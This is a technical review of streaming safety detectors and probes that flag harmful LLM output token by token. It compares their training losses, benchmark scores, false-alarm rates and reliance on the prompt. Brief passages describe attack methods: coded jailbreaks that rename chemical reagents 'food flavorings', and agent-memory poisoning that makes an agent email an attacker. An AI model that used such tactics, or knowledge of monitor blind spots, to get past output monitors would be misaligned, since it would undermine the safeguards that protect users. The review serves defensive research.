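Apart from its running average, a linear probe judges each token separately. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, replaced it with a small network that carries a memory from token to token. The network compresses the current activations, proposes a new memory from them, and mixes it with the old one:

new memory = (1 − g) · old memory + g · proposal.

The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the evidence. If one number in the memory is 0.2 and its proposed value is 0.9, a gate of 0.8 moves it to 0.76, while a gate of 0.1 moves it only to 0.27. Kelp also extends each change in the same direction, which is meant to anticipate rising risk, but in use the extension is 1/2048 of the change, too small to anticipate much.

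Kelp needs only one label per answer. Its loss trains the network to score the first ten tokens as harmless and the last ten according to the answer's label. In between, it penalises frequent changes and any fall in the harmful score. This assumes that harm starts late. But most unsafe answers in the Qwen team's timing test are unsafe from the first sentence, and Kelp's loss would penalise an immediate alarm on them.

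Even with the memory, Kelp's streaming accuracy depends heavily on the loss used to train it. Trained with an ordinary loss on the last token, Kelp had an F1 score of 84 on WildGuard prompts when only its final verdict counted, but 51 when any flagged token counted as an alarm, as it does in streaming. Trained with its own loss, it scored 85 on the final verdict and 83 when any flagged token counted.

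PGuard, from the same group at Alibaba, reads several layers and learns how much weight to give each one at each token. It has three versions, two of them with memory. Its training examples have labels for segments of the text, and the loss applies near the end of each segment. These labels give it more information about where harm occurs than one label per example would, and nobody has to label every token.

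SingProbe reads activations from one shallow, one middle and one deep layer of the model, and needs only whole-answer labels for response safety. Its loss resembles that of Constitutional Classifiers++ but avoids amplifying high scores early in training, when they are mostly noise. SingProbe weights all tokens equally while their scores are similar and shifts weight to the high-scoring ones as the scores spread out.

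### Choosing features instead of training a probe

The Kelp, PGuard and SingProbe teams all train a new network on the activations. NExT-Guard, the detector by Fang and colleagues from the previous section, uses a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a network that rewrites the list of activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. These entries, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Fang and colleagues record each feature's highest activity in every safe and unsafe example and calculate

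s = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples) / (spread in unsafe examples + spread in safe examples).

A feature that averages 6 in unsafe examples and 2 in safe ones, with a spread of 1 in each, has s = 2. The detector uses the 32 or so features with the highest s. At each token, the alarm score is the sum of these features' activity, each multiplied by its s.

By default, NExT-Guard reads the activations of Qwen3Guard-Gen, an 8-billion-parameter full-output detector, rather than those of the generating model. This lets it check any model's text, but the provider must run a second large model. Fang and colleagues also applied the method to plain Qwen3-8B, which was not trained as a safety detector. F1 was between 80 and 85 with features from a middle or late layer. Moving from an early layer to a middle one raised F1 by about 20 points on average.

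### Results and their limits

The table gives the main results on answers.

| Detector | Labels | F1 | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp | One per answer | 83.3 and 92.5 | Qwen3-8B's answers to WildGuard and S-Eval prompts, in StreamGuardBench | 20 million parameters; 0.42 ms per token, or 1.9% more time |
| NExT-Guard | One per example, to choose features | 84.3 | Average of SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0 | A second model of 8 billion parameters |
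| SingProbe | One per answer | 87.3 | Average of BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF, Aegis 2.0, WildGuard, XGuard, HarmBench, XSTest and ExpGuard | 0.2 to 0.5% more time per token |
| PGuard | One per segment | 86.0 | Average of BeaverTails, the Qwen3Guard test set, FineHarm, SafeRLHF, Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, XSTest and S-Eval | 0.8 to 2.3% lower output speed on a 122-billion-parameter model |

These scores can't be used to rank the detectors, because the test sets and generating models differ. The *SingProbe Technical Report* compares the losses more fairly, using the same generating model, training data and network for each. F1 was 85.4 with a loss that weighted all tokens equally, 86.3 with Kelp's loss, 86.5 with that of Constitutional Classifiers++ and 87.3 with SingProbe's, a range of less than two points. Every detector used SingProbe's network, so the comparison leaves out Kelp's memory.

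Memory made a larger difference in the tests of *PGuard*. On Qwen3.5-9B, the version without memory scored an F1 of 79.5, while the two versions with memory scored 83.3 and 86.0. The best separate detector in the same test, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 88.1, and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 83.0.

A detector with a good F1 score can still raise many false alarms. XSTest and OR-Bench are two sets built around harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. On harmless answers from these sets, PGuard's best version raised false alarms 4.4% of the time on average, compared with 0.45% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On harmless answers from WildChat, the rates were 4.7% and 1.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream might therefore be the better choice for a service with few unsafe answers, despite its lower F1.

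NExT-Guard's result depends heavily on the test sets. Its average of 84.3 is 6.6 points above that of the full-output detector whose activations it reads, but the entire advantage comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 against 63.2. It did slightly worse than that detector on BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0. The PGuard team tested the method on eight test sets, using plain Qwen3-8B instead of the safety detector that NExT-Guard reads by default. They had to choose the threshold themselves because no official setting was available. The average F1 was only 63.4, and F1 on XSTest was 17.9, with 58% of harmless answers flagged. The different set-up explains part of the gap between 84.3 and 63.4, but the gap still casts doubt on how well the chosen features work on new data.

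Of the unsafe answers they detected, PGuard's versions with memory flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of the answer and 92.3% within the first 20%. These percentages exclude the unsafe answers that PGuard missed, and they measure where in the answer the alarm came, not how long after the harm began. The test data include the Qwen team's answers, so many of these alarms may have come after harmful text had already appeared.

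A provider has to train a new probe on each new model's activations, but it does not need to collect and label that model's own answers first, because the training text can come from other models. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp on Qwen3-8B's activations while that model processed answers written by other models. Answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger model in the same family, worked almost as well as Qwen3-8B's own. Answers from a Llama model worked noticeably worse, and a mixture from several models narrowed the gap.

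### Do activations reveal more than the text?

A model's activations are computed from the prompt and the partial answer, so strictly speaking they add no information to that text, and anyone with a copy of the model could recompute them. A probe that reads the activations can use the results of a large model's processing, which a small text detector may be unable to reproduce. For example, Sharma and colleagues describe attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". To write a useful answer, the model must keep track of what the words stand for, and its activations may reflect this even when a small detector misses it.

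A probe can also predict harm that has not yet appeared. The SingProbe team recorded the probe's score at the end of 500 harmless prefixes, had the model continue each one eight times, and used a separate detector to judge the continuations. About 2% of continuations were unsafe in the lowest-scoring group, compared with 43% in the highest-scoring group. This shows that activations carry a useful signal, but a detector that read the prompt and prefix as text might have predicted the same outcomes. Researchers therefore need to compare probes with a strong detector that does not use activations to find out what activations add.

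The test of added value starts with the best score S that a detector can produce without activations. Researchers then add the activations H, keep the training and test examples the same, and measure the gain:

gain = A(S + H) − A(S).

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran this test on factual errors, not unsafe content. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

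They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer was wrong if it contained a number that did not exist. The other task was multiple choice. To get a score without activations, they trained one classifier on each of five inputs, which were the answer's identity, its form, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals that included the model's token probabilities and its consistency across repeated attempts. Another classifier combined the five scores. They then added a linear probe's score as a sixth input to the combining classifier.

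| Model and task | Activations alone | Without activations | With activations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8292 | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7916 | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response included | 0.7916 | 0.7689 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

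On the recall task, the probe alone has a high AUROC (0.94 for Qwen) but adds almost nothing, because the catalogue number alone already gave 0.98. On multiple choice, the probe alone is weaker but adds more. The last two rows show how a weak comparison can exaggerate the gain. Llama usually explained its choice, but the first score without activations used only the text of the option it chose. When Li, Ma and Wang added the full response, about a third of the gain disappeared.

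The gains look more alike as a share of the room left for improvement. For Qwen on recall, the score without activations is 0.0111 short of perfect, and adding activations closes 14% of that gap. The share is also 14% for Llama, 16% for Qwen on multiple choice, and 17% for Llama with its full response included. Adding activations therefore removed about a sixth of the remaining ranking errors on these tasks.

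That fraction may not carry over to unsafe content. A false statement can read just like a true one, so activations may add more for factual errors than for harmful instructions, which are usually plain in the text. If the harmful answer is coded, activations could instead add more than they do for factual errors. The study also used complete answers, while a streaming detector has to judge partial ones, which give a text detector less information.

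The closest evidence for unsafe content comes from Constitutional Classifiers++. When Sharma and colleagues averaged the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier, the combination stopped more attacks than either alone. It also did better than a combination of the Haiku classifier and another text classifier, which ranked the attacks more like the Haiku classifier than the probe did. They chose the best weights on the test data, which inflates the result, although equal weights did almost as well.

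The probe used Claude Sonnet 4, while both text classifiers were built on smaller models, so the comparison does not show whether the gain came from reading activations or from reading a larger model. Comparing the probe with a text classifier built on Sonnet 4 would distinguish the two explanations. The team had trained such a classifier to produce labels for the probe. Running it on every answer would take far more compute than running the probe, so the probe could still be the better choice for a provider even if the classifier caught just as much.

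## How much accuracy is lost by reading only the beginning?

A clean test would give the same detector the beginning of each answer, then the whole answer, and change nothing else. Few studies do this. Detectors that read only the beginning are usually trained differently from those that read the full output, and because their alarms are final, they have many chances to stop a safe answer. On chat answers, the measured losses range from almost nothing to 14 points of F1, depending mainly on whether developers trained the detector for unfinished text. On the actions of AI agents, the loss can be larger.

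### The same language model, with and without the ending

Li and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. For each of three sizes of Qwen2.5, they trained a full-output detector and tested it on complete answers and on every prefix. They also trained a Streaming Content Monitor of the same size on their word-by-word labels. They tested all the detectors on the same held-out tenth of FineHarm, about 2,900 answers. The last column gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign answers.

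| Parameters | Detector | Benign answers passed | Harmful answers caught | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Full-output | 96.80% | 94.54% | 95.74 |
| 0.5 billion | The same detector on every prefix | 87.57% | 90.57% | 88.77 |
| 0.5 billion | Streaming Content Monitor | 96.12% | 95.17% | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | Full-output | 98.15% | 98.28% | 98.19 |
| 1.5 billion | The same detector on every prefix | 79.19% | 98.67% | 87.79 |
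| 1.5 billion | Streaming Content Monitor | 97.91% | 97.97% | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | Full-output | 93.29% | 92.28% | 92.75 |
| 7 billion | The same detector on every prefix | 63.18% | 98.44% | 78.60 |
| 7 billion | Streaming Content Monitor | 97.72% | 97.19% | 97.45 |

When reading only the beginning of each answer, the largest full-output detector stopped 36.8% of benign answers, and its macro F1 fell from 92.75 to 78.60. The loss grew with model size, from 7 points to 10 and then 14. Part of the loss may come from the rule for when to stop an answer. Li and colleagues chose the rule that gave each detector its best F1 score, trying thresholds up to 0.9 and requiring up to ten flagged tokens. The two larger detectors did best at both limits, so an even more lenient rule might have stopped fewer benign answers.

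Training for unfinished answers removed nearly all of this loss. At 7 billion parameters, the monitor beat the full-output detector by almost five points, probably because something went wrong in the full-output detector's training rather than because reading less helps. That detector scored lower than both smaller full-output detectors, although larger models usually do at least as well on such tasks.

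The best detector of each kind has 1.5 billion parameters. The full-output detector scores 98.19, slightly higher than the partial-output detector's 97.91. On a test set of this size, that is roughly 52 errors against 60, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The test data were easy for both kinds of detector because they came from the same sources as the training data and included few of the sensitive but benign answers that FineHarm's filter removes. Harmful answers in the dataset also average 416 words, compared with 216 for benign ones, so a detector that reads the complete answer has length as an extra clue.

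### The loss on harder tests

Qwen3Guard has a full-output version and a streaming version, both scored on the same public test sets. Kavumba and colleagues collected these scores and added those of StreamGuard, their forecasting detector. The table gives F1 scores for the versions with 8 billion parameters. Both Qwen3Guard detectors use the strict setting, which counts "controversial" answers as unsafe.

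| Test set | Qwen3Guard, full-output | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 87.2 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 70.5 | 64.6 | 69.2 |
| BeaverTails | 86.6 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| XSTest | 92.1 | 87.5 | 89.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Average | 83.6 | 80.4 | 81.9 |

Here the streaming version loses about three points on average, far more than the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor lost on FineHarm. The loss is under one point on BeaverTails but nearly five on XSTest, where many harmless answers share their vocabulary with harmful ones. In such cases, later sentences often determine whether the answer is harmful, so a detector that must decide early would be expected to do worse. The largest loss, on SafeRLHF, is harder to interpret because even the full-output version scores only 70.5 there. That low score suggests that SafeRLHF's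 labellers defined unsafe content differently from the Qwen team.

Only part of the gap can come from missing text, because the two versions also work differently. The full-output version is a language model that writes its verdict as text, while the streaming version scores each token with a small classifier. By the last token, the streaming version has also read the complete answer, but it cannot withdraw an earlier alarm.

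StreamGuard's results suggest that better training can close part of the gap. It trails the full-output version by only 1.7 points on average, but its training targets came from that version. On HarmBench, StreamGuard did worse than Qwen3Guard-Stream.

A larger model did not make up for the loss. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 81.0 with 4 billion parameters and 80.4 with 8 billion. The smallest version that reads the complete answer, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 81.3 on the same six test sets in the same setting. On these tests, a provider that could wait for complete answers would therefore get slightly better verdicts from a much smaller model.

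The gap is similar in other languages. When each detector uses its better setting for each test set, the streaming versions score 2.1 to 3.0 points lower than the complete-answer versions on Chinese answers and 1.8 to 3.6 points lower on a multilingual test. In both cases, the gap is largest for the smallest model.

### How much of the answer is enough?

A provider that checks an answer only once also needs to know how accuracy grows as the detector reads more of the answer. Mishra and colleagues measured this on their 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven models, giving detectors from 0% to 100% of each answer in steps of 10%.

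Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google language model, labelled each pair by deciding whether the answer complied with a malicious intent. Two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs. One agreed with Gemini on 95.4% and the other on 92.6%, partly because most answers were plainly safe. The published totals imply that Gemini labelled 163 answers in this sample as harmful, and that the first person agreed on 138 of them and the second on only 94. Some of a detector's measured errors are therefore cases on which people disagree.

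The labels that came with the prompts matched Gemini's labels on only 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06.

Mishra and colleagues then trained five existing classifiers on complete answers and tested them on 6,998 other pairs, of which about 249 were harmful. They measured accuracy mainly by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as a lower threshold catches more harmful answers. Suppose a detector ranks ten answers by score, and the two harmful ones come first and fourth. A threshold low enough to catch only the first gives a precision of 1. The detector must flag four answers, two of them harmful, to catch both, which gives a precision of 0.5. The AUPRC is the average of these two precisions, 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of harmful answers,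 which is 0.036 in this test set.

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt alone | AUPRC, prompt and complete answer | Prompt alone as a share of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |

The classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their full-answer AUPRC after reading the first 30% of the answer. Four of the five gained most of their improvement over reading only the prompt within the first 10% of the answer.

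The 85 to 95% figure makes the loss look smaller than it is, because four of the classifiers already had more than half of their full score before the answer began. For example, if LAYA reaches 90% of its full score, it has gained only 64% of the improvement that the complete answer provides over the prompt alone. Llama Guard starts with a score near zero and reaches about 0.78 after reading 30% of the answer. That is 88% of its full score, but it is 0.22 short of a perfect score, nearly twice the 0.115 shortfall when it reads the complete answer.

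The choice of detector mattered more than the amount of text it read. Llama Guard scored higher after reading 30% of the answer than the other four classifiers did after reading all of it. Before Mishra and colleagues trained Llama Guard on their labels, its AUPRC on complete answers was only 0.252. A provider with a poorly matched detector may therefore gain more from retraining it than from waiting for more text.

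The sweep may also understate what an early detector can do. Mishra and colleagues chose each classifier's alarm threshold on complete answers and kept it for every prefix. Suppose harmful answers score around 0.9 when complete but 0.6 after 30%, while safe ones score 0.2 at that point. A threshold of 0.8 would catch none of the harmful answers at 30%, although a threshold of 0.4 would separate the two groups perfectly. Keeping the threshold fixed therefore lowers the reported F1 and coverage at short prefixes. It does not affect AUPRC, which covers all thresholds, but AUPRC may still be too low because none of the classifiers had trained on partial answers. The monitor of Li and colleagues shows how much that training can help.

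In another respect, the sweep is too generous, because it scores each prefix length separately, while a live detector's false alarms add up over repeated checks. Mishra and colleagues did not run a live detector, so their results do not include a false-alarm rate for one. A live service also can't determine when an answer is 30% complete, because the answer's final length is still unknown.

Li and colleagues ran their monitor token by token. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their length and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, the alarm came 18% of the way through, which is about 75 words, or four sentences out of 21, in a harmful answer of average length for their dataset. This average is well above the median of about 10% because some alarms came very late. In the worst case, the alarm came at the end of the answer, when the monitor is no faster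 than a full-output detector.

The sentence-by-sentence detector of Yu and colleagues gives similar results. Averaged over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences. On a test set that includes the model's reasoning before the answer, it caught 89.75% within two sentences and 99.81% within six. Yu and colleagues report that the detector keeps its accuracy on complete answers. Its average false-alarm rate in streaming was 7.41%, more than three times that of the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor on FineHarm, although the test sets differ.

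*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that nearly every harmful answer in typical collections is harmful from its first token, so much of the early accuracy on all these tests may come from the prompt.

### When the harm is an action

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a file system or an email account. A detector for agents reads the sequence of actions and must raise an alarm before a damaging action to prevent the harm.

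The loss was large in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs that go wrong without an attacker. The best model scored an average F1 of 80.34 on complete runs but 64.43 on partial ones. The partial test used 400 unsafe runs, cut off just after the first risky action, and the beginnings of 400 safe runs. Although every unsafe sample included the risky action, the best model still leaned strongly towards calling runs safe.

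Models built as safety detectors mostly scored below 40 on the partial runs. A detector that called every run safe would score about 33 if the average gives equal weight to safe and unsafe runs. The two tests sampled runs differently, so the 16-point difference does not isolate the effect of the missing text. Still, it suggests that results on chat answers, where the first sentence often reveals the harm, are a poor guide to how well a detector will judge an unfinished task.

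The loss was smaller in a second comparison of agent sessions. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks in which someone plants a false instruction in an agent's memory so that the agent later retrieves it and emails the attacker. Leong trained a classifier on the tool-call logs of 2,520 such sessions to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The AUC (called AUROC in the previous section) was 0.934 with features from before the email was sent and 0.990 with features from the whole session. This means that, out of every 1,000 pairs of one successful and one failed attack, the early classifier ranked about 66 in the wrong order, compared with about 10 for the whole-session classifier.

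The two scores are not directly comparable. As Leong points out, the session's length is unknown before the email is sent, so a detector that acts in time to prevent the attack cannot use it. Some of the whole-session classifier's advantage may come from information like this, which becomes available too late to prevent the attack.

The scores also depend heavily on how Leong tested the classifier. When related sessions could not appear in both training and testing, the whole-session AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.907. That drop is larger than the gap between the early and whole-session scores. The sessions contained only 22 distinct patterns of features, and a table of the usual outcome for each pattern did as well as the classifier. On patterns missing from the training data, the classifier was no more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Comparing the early and whole-session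 scores therefore gives little idea of how much accuracy an early detector would lose on unfamiliar attacks.

Leong also found that the classifier could not tell attacks from ordinary work. An agent that looks up a stored address and emails a colleague produces the same sequence of actions as an agent under attack. Depending on the set-up, 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions looked like attacks. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the classifier's alarms would be correct.

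### What happens when harmful answers are rare

Rarity has the same effect on detectors for chat answers, including ones with excellent test scores. Let π be the share of answers that are harmful, c the detector's coverage and f its false-alarm rate. Its precision is

precision = π · c / (π · c + (1 − π) · f).

The 1.5-billion-parameter monitor has a coverage of 97.97% and a false-alarm rate of 2.09%. On FineHarm, where 44% of answers are harmful, its precision is about 97%. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 3.66% of answers are harmful. If the monitor kept the same coverage and false-alarm rate there, its precision would be

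0.0366 × 0.9797 / (0.0366 × 0.9797 + 0.9634 × 0.0209) = 0.64.

More than a third of the monitor's alarms would then stop a safe answer. About half of the prompts in that corpus are labeled malicious, so harmful answers are probably rarer on an ordinary chat service. If 0.1% of answers were harmful, 95.5% of the monitor's alarms would stop a safe answer.

The table shows the calculation for all three detectors with 1.5 billion parameters. The two middle columns assume 100,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful.

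| Detector | Harmful answers caught, of 100 | Safe answers stopped, of 99,900 | Precision if 0.1% are harmful | Precision if 3.66% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-output | 98 | 1,848 | 5.0% | 67% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 98 | 2,088 | 4.5% | 64% |
| Full-output detector on every prefix | 99 | 20,789 | 0.5% | 15% |

The monitor and the full-output detector catch almost the same number of harmful answers. Nearly all of the difference between them is in false alarms, with the monitor stopping answers to about 240 more users who asked harmless questions. On FineHarm, the same difference is about four answers. Running the full-output detector on every prefix would catch one more harmful answer than the monitor but stop about 18,700 more safe ones.

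These figures hold only if the error rates on FineHarm carry over to real traffic, and they may not. More than a third of the benign answers in FineHarm respond to harmful prompts, which makes them harder to judge than ordinary conversation. But the dataset's filter also removed many delicate answers that a real service would produce, so the false-alarm rate in use could be lower or higher than 2.09%.

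If 0.1% of answers are harmful, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. That is roughly a twentieth of its measured rate, and the monitor would have to reach it while still catching as many harmful answers. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse about 0.1% of ordinary conversations when they tested Constitutional Classifiers++. FineHarm's test set is too small to show whether a detector meets this standard, because a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise only one or two false alarms on the set's roughly 1,600 benign answers.

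## Does an early alarm mean that harmful content has appeared?

An early alarm does not always mean that harmful content has appeared, because the detector may be reacting to the prompt. A prefix-only detector reads the prompt together with the answer, and in the standard test sets most harmful answers follow harmful prompts. A detector can therefore flag these answers at the first word and usually be right, even if it ignores what the answer says. To find out whether a detector responds to the answer's content, researchers have to test it on cases where the prompt does not show whether the answer is harmful.

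### What the prompt gives away

In FineHarm, the dataset built by Li and colleagues, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers follow harmful prompts, as do 6,091 of the 16,245 benign answers. A rule that stopped every answer to a harmful prompt would therefore catch 98.8% of harmful answers and stop 37.5% of benign ones without reading the answers. The table compares this rule, applied to the whole dataset, with the results of two 7-billion-parameter detectors on the held-out tenth.

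| Method | Benign answers passed | Harmful answers caught | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every answer to a harmful prompt | 62.5% | 98.8% | 78.3 |
| Full-output detector run on every prefix | 63.2% | 98.4% | 78.6 |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.5 |

The full-output detector performs almost exactly like the rule that ignores the answer. The detector may have been classifying prompts rather than answers, but the totals can't prove this, because two methods can reach the same rates by stopping different answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter version must have used more than the prompt, because it passed 79% of benign answers in the same test.

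The Streaming Content Monitor clearly uses the answer. It stopped only 2.3% of benign answers, and even if every benign answer it stopped had followed a harmful prompt, it still passed about 94% of the benign answers to such prompts. However, it may need only the prompt and the first few words of the answer in most cases, because models often begin a refusal with an apology and a compliant answer with "Sure".

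FineHarm contains only 160 cases where a harmless prompt leads to a harmful answer, or about 16 in a tenth of the dataset. A detector that missed them all would lose just 1.2 percentage points of coverage. Yet a service most needs an output detector for these answers, because a check on the prompt would let them through.

Li and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to learn position-based shortcuts from their data, because harmful words are spread roughly evenly over the answers. But this even spread does not show where the harm begins, since an answer that is harmful from the first sentence to the last would have it too.

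### Two answers to one prompt

*HaloGuard 2.0*, from the company Astroware AI, describes a more direct test. Its developers collected 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A detector gets the pair right if it raises an alarm on the unsafe answer only. A detector that judges by the prompt alone treats both answers alike, so it gets no pairs right.

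The detector in *HaloGuard 2.0* is a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters that scores every token. The team first trained a base version on 478,532 answers, with boundary labels like those of Qwen3Guard-Stream. They also gave tokens within 16 positions of the start of the harm five times the normal weight, to teach the detector when to raise an alarm. But this weighting applied only to answers with safe text before the harm, and only 3,122 of the 144,721 unsafe answers had such text. In the other unsafe answers, the target was "unsafe" from the first token, so training rewarded the detector for judging the prompt, which was almost all it had seen by then.

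The base version had these results on the 332 pairs:

| Alarm raised on | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe answer only | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both answers | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither answer | 134 | 40.4% |
| The safe answer only | 0 | 0% |

The detector raised 198 alarms on unsafe answers and 152 on safe ones, so an alarm was correct 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the unsafe answers, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

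The detector treated the two answers alike in 86% of pairs, which is stronger evidence that it was judging the prompt than the zero in the last row. *HaloGuard 2.0* takes that zero as proof, arguing that a detector that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards. This argument is weak because a detector that read them perfectly would never get a pair backwards either. The 46 correct pairs, with none reversed, suggest that the detector used some information from the answers.

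The timing of false alarms on ordinary test sets also suggests that early alarms depend largely on the prompt. In an intermediate version of the detector, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer. The average score at the first token was 0.59 on safe answers that the detector went on to flag and 0.24 on safe answers that it passed. One token contains very little information about an answer, so most of that difference must come from the prompt.

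### Correcting the reliance on the prompt

Adding more safe answers on sensitive subjects did not solve the problem. When the HaloGuard team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe, the false-alarm rate halved, but coverage fell by 17 points. The detector had begun to treat whole subjects as safe because it had no unsafe answers to the same prompts to learn the difference from.

The team therefore generated 106,043 new answers, pairing each safe answer with an unsafe one that had the same prompt and similar vocabulary and length. About half of the unsafe answers open with safe text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The team generated the safe and harmful parts of these answers separately, so it knew exactly where the harmful part began.

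In an early version of this data, different models wrote the safe and unsafe answers in each pair. A detector trained on it got 88% of the test pairs right, up from 13.9%, but its average F1 on six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. The developers think the detector had partly learned to recognise which model wrote an answer, so the 88% is poor evidence that it had learned to detect harm. In the final data, the same model wrote both answers in each pair.

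The team then trained a copy of the base detector on the new pairs and released a model whose weights are the average of the two. Its F1 on the six test sets was 83.6, compared with 72.8 for the base detector, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains were on XSTest, where the false-alarm rate fell from 14.1% to 5.4%, and WildGuard, where it fell from 14.1% to 4.9%. Less reliance on the prompt should help most on these two sets, because they consist mostly of safe answers, many of them to harmful-sounding prompts. The team excluded the test answers from the new data but used the base detector's errors on the test sets to decide what to generate, so the gains may be larger than they would be on unfamiliar data.

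In an earlier round of training, averaging the weights made the detector worse at catching harm that begins mid-answer. The averaged model's recall for such harm, called onset recall, was 47.6%, compared with 72.6% for the copy trained on the pairs alone. The averaged model did better on the public test sets, with an F1 of 81.0 compared with 76.3, so a developer who chose by F1 would have picked it despite its much lower onset recall. The released model comes from a later round, so its onset recall may differ.

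### A benchmark for late harm

The *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces SingStreamBench, which tests whether detectors raise no alarm during safe text and raise one when harm begins. It has 210 manually checked examples, and a larger version has 2,428. The examples fall into six tiers.

| Tier | Prompt | Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance, for comparison |
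| 1 | Unsafe | A safe refusal | Detects alarms caused by the prompt |
| 2 | Original | A safe opening with a safe continuation | Detects alarms caused by the opening |
| 3 | Original | Background or a disclaimer, then unsafe text | Tests whether a safe opening delays the alarm |
| 4 | Background text, then the question | Original unsafe answer | Tests whether a longer prompt confuses the detector |
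| 5 | One unsafe question among safe ones | Safe text, then unsafe text | Combines a complex prompt with late harm |

To locate the onset of harmful content, the language model Kimi-K2.6 read each answer from the beginning, adding one sentence at a time, until it judged the text unsafe. The onset is the start of the last sentence added. This method avoids FineHarm's word-by-word labels, which the SingProbe paper found noisy on inspection. It locates the onset less precisely than word-by-word labels would, but it lets the model judge words in context.

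The benchmark reports AUROC for both answers and tokens. Answer AUROC is the probability that an unsafe answer gets a higher maximum token score than a safe one. Token AUROC is the probability that a token labelled unsafe gets a higher score than one labelled safe. A detector that gave every token of an unsafe answer a high score, including the harmless opening, could rank answers perfectly and still do badly on tokens.

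The table compares Qwen3Guard-Stream with SingProbe and the three probes that differ from it only in their loss.

| Detector | SingStreamBench, answers | SingStreamBench, tokens | Larger version, tokens | FineHarm, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion, strict | 0.962 | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.955 |
| Probe with equal weights | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| Probe with Kelp's loss | 0.994 | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.951 |
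| Probe with the loss of Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.956 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 |

The five token scores lie within 0.01 of one another on FineHarm but differ by up to 0.09 on SingStreamBench, where more answers begin with safe text. Differences in timing are therefore harder to see on FineHarm. The probe with Kelp's loss is the best of the five at ranking answers but only fourth at ranking tokens, so a detector that judges whole answers well can still raise its alarm at the wrong time.

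SingProbe shows no clear advantage over the probe trained with the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss. The gap between the probes and Qwen3Guard-Stream is harder to interpret because Kimi-K2.6 labelled both the benchmark and some of the probes' training data. The probes may have learned to reproduce its labels, which would raise their scores on the benchmark. The main results pool the six tiers, so they do not show whether a detector's errors come from unsafe prompts or from misleading openings. They also do not show how many tokens late an alarm would be, because AUROC is calculated from the ranking of scores, without setting a threshold.

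### Success or premature alarm?

SingStreamBench treats a high score before the onset of harmful content as an error. Fang and colleagues make the same assumption about their 300 marked answers when they call the early alarms of Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor premature.

Kavumba and colleagues, who trained StreamGuard to forecast harm, would count these early alarms as successes. Their timing test limits how late an alarm can come, but not how early. On this view, a service that recognises that an answer will become harmful has no reason to show the user the first harmful sentence.

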